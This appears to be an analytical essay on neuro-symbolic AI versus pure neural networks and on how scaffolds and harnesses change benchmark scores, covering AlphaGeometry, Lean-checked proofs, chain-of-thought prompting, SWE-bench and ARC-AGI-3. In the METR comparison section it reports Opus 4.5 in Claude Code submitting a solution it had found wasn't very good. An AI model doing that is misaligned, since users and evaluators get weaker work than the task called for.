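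Meanwhile, language models learned from text without first being given hand-written knowledge. In 1995 Lenat gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", in which "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics do not resolve such questions. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* that a network trained on text, then on a large set of similar questions, correctly answered 90.1% of the standard collection. They warned that networks can exploit accidental word clues in these questions.

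Marcus, Lenat's co-author in 2023, concluded instead in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Cyc might not be the answer, but that somebody still had to get machines to represent common sense and reason with it. ChatGPT had told the two of them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

### The case for a hybrid, premise by premise

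Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known advocate of neuro-symbolic AI. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he listed ten limits of neural networks. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), these include a need for large amounts of data, poor transfer to situations that differ slightly from the training examples, and trouble with hierarchical structure.

**Neural networks fail to generalise systematically.** Systematic generalisation means applying a rule to any item it covers, including items never seen in training. In an example Marcus has used since the 1990s, a small network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, whose last digit is always 0. A person asked to copy 1111 would answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110, because training has only pushed the weights that control its last output digit towards producing 0.

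Larger experiments found the same weakness. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions. A network that had seen "jump" only by itself correctly translated at most 1.2% of the longer commands containing it. But in 2023 they trained a standard transformer on a stream of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so that it had to practise combining new words. Its error rate on the "jump" test was below 1%. They had changed the training without adding a symbolic module. So the premise was accurate for the networks of 2018, but not for neural networks in general.

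**Symbolic programs generalise by construction.** The rule "output x" copies any number, odd or even, because x is a variable that can stand for anything. But this only helps once a problem is already in symbols. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus grants that operations over variables don't explain learning, and gives this as the basic reason for wanting a hybrid. Translating the world into symbols is hard, as the people who typed knowledge into Cyc found. Neural networks can do the translation, though early ones did it badly. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, when Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language, the output looked right at first but had the date touching the object.

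The conclusion that reliable reasoning needs a hybrid is open to question, because a network might learn to manipulate symbols by itself, without a separate symbolic module. Marcus is well aware of this possibility, and his *The Next Decade in AI* distinguishes networks that manipulate symbols from networks that don't do so at all. If training can produce the first kind, the premises support the need for symbols but not for a separate module. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* raises the related objection that people don't have tidy world models either, but messy patterns of thought that approximate such models when they work well.

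Other advocates have built specific methods for connecting neural networks with symbolic logic. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist in London, and Luís Lamb argued that networks should learn and symbolic descriptions should support reasoning and explanation. D'Avila Garcez also co-invented logic tensor networks, which turn a rule into part of the training error. Truth becomes a number between 0 and 1. If A and B have truth values a and b, one common formula gives "if A then B" the value 1 − a + ab. Suppose a network is 0.9 sure that a picture shows a cat but only 0.3 sure that it shows a mammal. The rule "cats are mammals" then has the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37. Training pushes this value towards 1, so the network learns to be consistent. However, nothing enforces the rule after training, so the network can still break it on a new picture.

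Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, puts the symbolic part outside the model. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argue that language models can't plan alone but are good at proposing candidate plans.

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. An external program, the verifier, simulates the plan and tests it against the rules.
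3. If a step fails, software sends the verifier's complaint back to the model, which tries again.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

A correct verifier never passes a bad plan, so any plan it accepts follows the rules, but the model may never propose a valid one. On Blocksworld, a classic block-stacking exercise, the loop solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds. It solved only about 10% when the names of objects and actions were disguised, so the model's guesses seem to have relied on familiar words.

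Part of this argument was soon out of date. In September 2024, Kambhampati's own group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, without a verifier. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of problems that needed 20 steps or more. The claim that language models "can't plan" no longer fit the best models, though external checking was still useful for long plans.

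Opponents of hybrids have also made predictions. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told a journalist in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". Sutton told Nature in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His reason, set out in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, is that methods which exploit more computation keep beating methods built on human insight. Scientific American gives a counterexample in Stockfish, the leading chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves.

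### A survey and a robot experiment

Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sided with Marcus. The association asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Scientific American reports that the vast majority said no and that most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be needed. In the association's own report, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey measures opinion in one professional society, many of whose members built careers on symbolic methods, and the questions were about what is eventually possible, with no date given. The results don't show whether a hybrid would beat a network on any particular task.

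An experiment from Tufts University in early 2026 made that comparison. Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz gave robots the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of blocks must be moved one at a time to a new place without putting any block on a smaller one. Their hybrid used neural networks to recognize patterns and a symbolic planner to choose the moves. Its rivals were vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Marcus quotes the results in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best rival 34%. With four blocks, a version neither system had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the rivals never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

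These differences are large, but the four-block result is weaker evidence about generalisation than it looks. Three blocks take seven moves and four take fifteen. If every move is equally likely to fail, a robot that finishes seven moves 34% of the time gets each move right about 86% of the time. At that rate it would finish fifteen moves only 10% of the time, even if it chose every move correctly. Most of the fall from 34% to zero could therefore come from accumulated errors in carrying out the moves. The same calculation predicts a score of about 90% for the hybrid on four blocks. It scored 78%, so accumulated errors don't fully explain its decline either.

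The task also suits a planner unusually well, because a few lines of ordinary code can solve the Tower of Hanoi at any size. Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built and that a general one would have to work out on its own what each task requires.

Hybrids seem to learn from much less data when the structure of a task is known in advance. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built one that recognises objects with a neural network and answers questions about their positions with a symbolic program. By her account in Scientific American, a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

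Symbolic methods without any neural network have also done better than many expected. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic program from 2026 that scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. This is useful when money is short, but mathematics has provided a much bigger test.

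### AlphaGeometry: who does the reasoning?

Mathematics should be the best case for hybrids. Its rules are exact, so hybrids avoid the trouble Cyc had with exceptions, and one wrong step makes a proof invalid. In January 2024, Trieu Trinh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced AlphaGeometry in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. The system solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school students.

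Olympiad geometry proofs often depend on adding a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. As a simple example, the task might be to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC. AlphaGeometry works in a loop.

1. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from the given facts. It applies geometric rules and also solves equations between angles and lengths. Suppose that it gets stuck here.
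2. A language model reads the facts and proposes a construction, such as the midpoint D of BC.
3. The engine runs again with D included. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three equal sides, so they match, and the angles at B and C are equal.
4. If the engine is still stuck, the model proposes another construction.

The model's training data also came from the engine. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, used the engine to derive their consequences, and traced each result back to the facts it depended on. Points that were used in a proof but did not appear in its conclusion became examples of useful constructions. This produced 100 million synthetic proofs, about nine million of which included such constructions.

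The test had 30 Olympiad problems, of which an average gold medallist would solve 25.9. The table combines the original ablations with two later symbolic results.

| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with equation-solving added | 14 |
| The same engine, with GPT-4 proposing constructions | 15 |
| The same engine, with hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
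| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Similar engine plus Wu's method, no network (2024) | 21 |
| HAGeo, no network (2025) | 28 |

With its trained model, AlphaGeometry solved 11 more problems than its symbolic engine alone and seven more than the engine with hand-written rules. Later work showed that gains like these don't require a trained model. In April 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues returned to Wu's method, a 1970s technique that translates geometry into polynomial equations. Combined with an engine like AlphaGeometry's, it solved 21 problems on an ordinary laptop processor with five minutes per problem. In late 2025, Boyan Duan and colleagues published HAGeo, which chooses extra points by hand-written heuristics and solves 28. They found that even adding points at random reached roughly the level of a silver medallist.

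So in this domain the network was replaceable and the symbolic engine did the reasoning. The ablations in the 2024 paper were sound, but they compared the model only with the heuristics its developers had tried, and better ones existed. Thirty problems is also a small test, and tuning a method on the same thirty for years can make it look better than it is.

### From AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

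Most of mathematics has no engine that can derive everything of interest, but it does have proof checkers. Lean, the most widely used in AI research, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small trusted program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. The program doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement.

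Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean during its search for proofs. A network takes what remains to be proved and generates a possible next step. Lean either rejects the step or applies it and returns the remaining goals. A search program explores the most promising branches, and the network is trained by reinforcement learning on the proofs that Lean accepts. DeepMind prepared about 80 million formal problems for this training. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a successor to AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

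Lean turned out to be unnecessary a year later, when general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The solved problems included one in geometry, which the models solved without a geometry engine.

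Aristotle, a system from the mathematical AI company Harmonic, is close to a control because it combined a language model with Lean and a geometry engine. It also solved five of the six problems. None of the three companies disclosed enough to compare the systems at matched compute, but if reliable proof had required a symbolic component, the two models without one should have done clearly worse. The part of AlphaProof's approach that carried over was training on problems with checkable answers.

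In 2026 Lean was used in a different role, to confirm a proof that AI models had already found. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the models found the proof on October 18 and that the Lean version followed the next day.

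The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was in Lean from the start. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line proof on November 20. He had worked with Claude, the company's general model, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

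| System | What the network does | What the symbolic part does |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Nothing | All the reasoning |
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | Proposes extra points | Derives everything else |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Proposes proof steps | Applies and checks each step during the search |
| Google and OpenAI at the 2025 Olympiad | Writes the whole proof in English | No formal checker or engine |
| Riemann hypothesis proof, 2026 | Writes the proof in Lean, with human guidance | Checks the proof |

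In systems further down the table, more of the reasoning happens in the network and less in the symbolic part, but the checker still matters. No group of referees could have read 17 million lines even in a year, so without Lean nobody would have had grounds to believe the proof. Lean also reports where a step fails, so a model that writes in it can repair mistakes as it goes. Only a rerun without Lean would show how much the search for the proof depended on this feedback.

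Lean's main library, Mathlib, was built largely by hand, as Cyc was. Hundreds of volunteers contributed, and it holds more than 200,000 theorems in a formal language. Unlike common-sense rules, mathematical definitions have no exceptions, and the computer checks every entry. Hand-entered knowledge did become a foundation for machine reasoning in mathematics, the one field where people could state it exactly.

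### Two readings of GPT-6 Astra

The same question came up outside mathematics in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes notes the model kept in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes record positions, controls and turn counts. Earlier models' notes were similar but less precise. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, then solvers for combat and for moving patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened on screen.

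In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that after nearly a decade of arguing for symbolic world models, he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates them. He called this verdict very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is. Earlier that year, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argued more broadly that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while saying publicly that scale is enough.

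The same notes can also be read as evidence for Hinton's position. Nobody has reported a symbolic module inside Astra. As far as the published evidence shows, a trained network learned to write symbols, much as a student learns algebra, and it wrote any programs it ran. On this reading, the code interpreter is ordinary scaffolding, and training produced an ability that critics said would require extra machinery.

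The notes are limited evidence for either side. When ARC Prize let Astra also keep its hidden reasoning between moves, its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. The readable notes therefore held only part of what the model was using, and outsiders can't see whether the rest is symbolic in any useful sense.

The disagreement is smaller when each prediction is judged separately. Marcus predicted that strong reasoning would involve explicit symbols and models of the world, and Astra's behaviour fits that. He and others also predicted that neural networks would work best alongside classical tools, which Lean and the code interpreters support. But the argument in 2018 and 2020 was that networks would fall short without hybrid *architectures*, and a network that learns symbolic notation through training is evidence against that. The same evidence supports Hinton's forecast, except for the word "everything".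 Sutton's warning against manually crafted symbolic elements holds up less well in mathematics, where Lean and Mathlib are such elements and the year's largest result relied on them for its acceptance.

### Verdicts as of December 2026

Cyc's grade is "idea returned later in another form". The project's diagnosis that machines needed an enormous stock of everyday knowledge looks right, but language models later acquired that knowledge from text, without the hand-built start that Lenat thought indispensable. The forecast of a crossover around 1994 failed. None of the five grades covers plain failure, so this one overrates the prediction.

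The claim that reliable reasoning requires a built-in symbolic module gets the rating "gain real but from another cause". Reasoning improved greatly between 2018 and 2026, and the systems that improved most were general networks with better training and more computation. The clearest evidence is the 2025 Olympiad, where networks with and without symbolic parts reached the same score on the same problems.

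Hybrids with a purpose-built symbolic engine, such as AlphaGeometry and the Tufts robot, belong under "gain real but narrow or small". They won by wide margins on tasks whose rules their designers could write down. The LLM-Modulo proposal belongs in the same category because an external verifier helps a great deal in mathematics, programming and formal planning, but few everyday questions have one.

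Marcus's reading of Astra is unresolved. His claim about "symbolic world models" specified neither a date nor the size of the effect, and the term could cover anything from a logic engine to a page of neat notes. A useful test would make Astra keep its notes in ordinary prose, with the same computation and hidden state, and measure how far its score fell. A large drop would show that the score depended on the symbols, but not whether anyone needs to build them in.

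## Scaffolding around language models, 2022 to 2026

Scaffolding leaves all the reasoning to the language model, whereas Lean and the geometry engines do part of it outside the network. Scaffolding changes only how people run the model, first through better prompts and later through software that calls the model repeatedly. In 2023 many people expected this to turn chatbots into agents that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision.

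### Prompting a model to write out its steps

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A standard prompt at the time showed the model a few questions with answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues added the working to each example. For a question about someone who has three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away seven, the example would show 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 29, not just "29". The model's weights stayed the same, but the model imitated the examples and wrote out its working before it answered.

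Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The method needed a large model. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 9.6% to 29.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1% because it wrote fluent but incorrect reasoning.

Wei and colleagues also tested what caused the gain, using an older Google model whose score rose from 6.5% to 14.3% when it wrote out its working. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead, and 6.1% when it gave the answer before the working. The model therefore had to write down intermediate results and read them back before answering, since neither longer output alone nor seeing worked examples helped. This fits the idea that chain of thought supplies serial depth.

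Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and just added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Adding it raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same problems from 10.4% to 40.7%. The sentence is too short to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do the steps.

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind, added a search program to a language model. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. With 2, 5, 8 and 11, one solution is (11 − 5) × (8 ÷ 2).

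1. GPT-4 lists possible first steps, such as 11 − 5 = 6, which leaves 2, 6 and 8.
2. A second prompt has GPT-4 rate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24: sure, maybe or impossible.
3. The software keeps the five most promising candidates and drops the rest.
4. It repeats the process until one number is left.

On 100 hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with the tree search. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already gone wrong at the first step, and the model did not go back to fix the error. But repetition alone could produce much of the gain. When GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains for each puzzle, at least one was correct for 49% of puzzles, at roughly two thirds of the cost of the tree search. The correct chain is easy to pick out in this game because anyone can check the arithmetic. The tree search therefore accounted for only about 25 points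 of the 70-point gain.

### AutoGPT and the agents of 2023

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, and GPT-4 wrote a plan, criticised it and chose a command, such as a web search or a file edit. The program carried out the command, added the result to the prompt and called GPT-4 again. AutoGPT received over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering. Few enthusiasts said which tasks they expected such programs to complete, or by when.

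Test results were poor. GAIA, a test published that November, has 466 questions that a person can answer with a web browser and some time. People answered 92% of them correctly. One of its authors worked on AutoGPT, so the test was unlikely to have been designed to make such agents look bad.

| System | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
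| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT helped a little on the easiest questions and did worse than plain GPT-4 on those of medium difficulty. Small errors add up over long tasks, as they did for the Tower of Hanoi robots. A loop lets the model take more steps without making any step more reliable.

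### Two forecasts of large gains

Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) made a more careful case in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed prompting, tools, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training compute that would bring the same improvement. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

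The PaLM scores illustrate the measure. Training the 540-billion-parameter model took about 8.5 times as much compute as training the 62-billion one. Without chain of thought, that extra compute raised the score from 9.6% to 17.9%. With chain of thought, the smaller model scored 29.9%, so the prompt helped more than an 8.5-fold increase in compute. The exact multiple depends on the assumed relationship between compute and score. If every further 8.5-fold increase also added 8.3 points, matching the 20.3-point gain would take about 2.4 such increases, or nearly 190 times the compute. Chain of thought lowered the 8-billion model's score, so its multiple is below one.

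A compute-equivalent gain applies only to a specific combination of method, model and test. Multiplying the gains of several methods can overstate their combined effect, because two methods may fix the same failure.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the bolder forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models had abilities they couldn't use because of simple obstacles, such as having no tools, no long-term memory and no time to think before answering. He called removing these obstacles "unhobbling". He expected that by 2027 unhobbling, more compute and better algorithms would together produce something like a remote co-worker that could do the job of an AI researcher.

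His evidence included results from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. On its tasks, untuned GPT-4 scored 5%, OpenAI's released version scored 20%, and later versions with better tuning, tools and scaffolding reached nearly 40%. The first 15-point gain came from training, and the rest came from a mixture of training, tools and scaffolding. "Unhobbling" covers all of these, so a forecast of gains from unhobbling can come true even if scaffolding contributes very little.

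### Elaborate and minimal scaffolds on the same model

Programming offers the cleanest comparisons, because developers have run many scaffolds on the same models. SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, gives an agent real bug reports from open-source projects, and the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues at Princeton built SWE-agent, which gave models special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With GPT-4 Turbo it fixed 18.0% of the bugs in a 300-problem version of the benchmark, compared with 11.0% when the model had only an ordinary command line.

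In 2025 the same group released mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only the command line. On a different 500-problem version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed about 65% of the bugs with mini-SWE-agent and about 67% with the full SWE-agent. The special commands therefore raised the number of fixed bugs by about 3%, compared with more than 50% in the earlier test. The two tests used different problem sets, so their absolute scores aren't comparable.

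METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) makes a similar comparison with commercial products. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR normally uses two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate them, then carries out the top-rated action. Critics suspected that these scaffolds understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own programming tools, Claude Code and Codex.

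METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code over ReAct or for Codex over Triframe. To judge the uncertainty, it randomly resampled its results many times and recalculated the horizons. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

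The comparison is somewhat unfair to the products, because they are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help when there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. As of December 2026, both models are several generations old, and METR has not published a newer comparison of this kind.

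Scaffolds still make a large difference on some tests. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports results on a benchmark in which agents reproduce the findings of scientific papers. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, and corrections to the grading raised the second score to 95%. The same model gained nothing from Claude Code in METR's tests, so how much a scaffold helps depends on the task and on how good the scaffold it is compared with is.

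### Why a scaffold's advantage can shrink

A scaffold helps by supplying a step that the model doesn't take unprompted. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, 30 of them because it never checks its work, and a scaffold that forces a check lets it solve 20 of those 30. The developer then trains the next model with rewards for correct final answers, and it learns to check by itself. The new model fails 25 tasks, only four of them for lack of checking, so the same scaffold can now help with at most four.

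Reasoning models write long chains of thought without chain-of-thought prompting. They also often backtrack from dead ends, which Tree of Thoughts needed outside software to do.

Scaffolding can also hurt performance. In mid-2026, ARC Prize gave its first milestone award for the ARC-AGI-3 games to Tufa Labs, whose small open model played by writing and running Python. The team reported that hand-crafted tools made the model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images of the board. The third-place entry included a system for generating several candidate moves and choosing among them, but its best run had that system switched off.

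Training can also make a model depend on its harness, the software that runs it. If a model always has access to its earlier reasoning during training, training does little to teach it to write everything important in its visible notes. A harness that deletes the reasoning then removes information the model relied on. This happened on ARC-AGI-3, where the choice of harness changed scores more than on any other prominent benchmark.

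### ARC-AGI-3 from below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

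The games come in two main sets. Anyone can study the 25 public games, while ARC Prize keeps the semi-private ones for its own tests of leading models. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. Scores on the two sets are not comparable.

The best model score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined two later models, which also scored below 1%. They often saw what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one button rotated a container and by its sixth that another button poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and sometimes won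 a level by luck and carried a wrong theory into the next one. GPT-5.5 repeatedly named the right idea and then dropped it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers another explanation for some of this behaviour. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

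OpenAI changed two settings, both already standard in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, replaced a long history with a summary written by the model. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published no score for either setting alone.

ARC Prize then began to test models in two ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it choose which visible notes to carry forward. Its provider adapter also uses the developer's own features for keeping hidden reasoning and summarising long histories. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September came from the standard harness and its 99.9% from the provider adapter. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% with the harness and 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.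 ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model, evidently the adapter score for the newest models.

The custom harnesses in the table come from outside teams, who add their own methods and tools.

| Set | Model | Standard harness | Provider's context features | Custom harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – | – |
| Semi-private | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | – |
| Semi-private | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – | – |
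| Semi-private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | – |
| Semi-private | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | – |
| Semi-private | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |
| Semi-private | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | – |
| Semi-private | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | – |
| Semi-private | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | – |
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 95.4% |
| Public | Claude Opus 4.8, with Fable 5 as a backup | – | – | 99.0% |

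The standard column isn't perfectly uniform. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The effect of this change is probably small compared with the rise in scores from under 1% to about 80%. The standard scores for Gemini 4 Argon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal's news article.

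### How much came from the model and how much from the harness

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, and news outlets compared this score with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and admits that TNW had made the same comparison.

The semi-private scores allow a rough division of the 92-point rise between the model and the harness. Changing the model from Sol to Astra under the standard harness added 55 points, and switching Astra to the adapter added the other 37. By this count, about 60% of the rise came from the model and 40% from the harness.

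The shares change if the harness is counted first. ARC Prize has published no adapter score for Sol on the semi-private set, but on the public set OpenAI's two settings added 25 points, nearly tripling the score. If they also added 25 points on the semi-private set, Sol would have reached about 33%, and the new model would account for the remaining 67 points. If they nearly tripled the score instead, Sol would have reached about 23%, and the new model would account for 77. The model's share of the rise is therefore between 60% and 84%. Both changes had large effects, and the better harness added more points when used with the better model. The model's share includes everything OpenAI changed between Sol and Astra, possibly including recurrence inside the network.

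Extra computation doesn't explain the harness's contribution. ARC Prize spent about $26,100 on Astra's best standard run and $18,800 on its best adapter run. When both harnesses solved a game, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. This is unusual, since the winner in most comparisons of this kind has had more computation.

ARC Prize also ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which set how much the model thinks before it acts.

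| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking per move mostly helps with the standard harness, as it would for a player who keeps having to work out the game afresh, but it hardly matters with the adapter. If "none" in the top row really turns hidden reasoning off, the adapter has little of it to preserve, yet the score still rises by more than 60 points. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a better record of the game so far. The value of such a record may also explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with no hidden reasoning than with a little, since a model that can't think privately has to think in the visible text, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain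 that result, and each score comes from a single run.

By the benchmark's own measure, Astra with the adapter played better than people, using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels at maximum effort. It cost about $340 a game, compared with the about $13 a game that ARC Prize paid its human testers. The $340 figure assumes that the semi-private set has 55 games, the number ARC Prize gave earlier in the year.

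### What custom harnesses added

Much more elaborate software got older models to similar scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one such harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model decides what the objects on the screen are and writes the game's rules as a program. It then tests the program's predictions against what has happened and uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% with Schema, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

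Some of this gain came from using a stronger model or setting to rerun any game on which Schema scored below 80, and keeping the better result. The games were also public, so Schema's designers could see what kind of problem they were designing for. Even so, reruns alone can't explain a rise from 13% to 95%, and writing the rules as a program probably helped a great deal.

NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, and argued that system design can unlock frontier-level performance on long tasks. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes nearly the same result with the same model and a general-purpose toolkit. In both comparisons, the 30% is ARC Prize's score on the semi-private set. Outside teams can't normally run that set, so the scores NVIDIA and Strands Agents reported for their own systems almost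 certainly come from the public games. Several quite different harnesses reached nearly 100%, so no single design can be essential.

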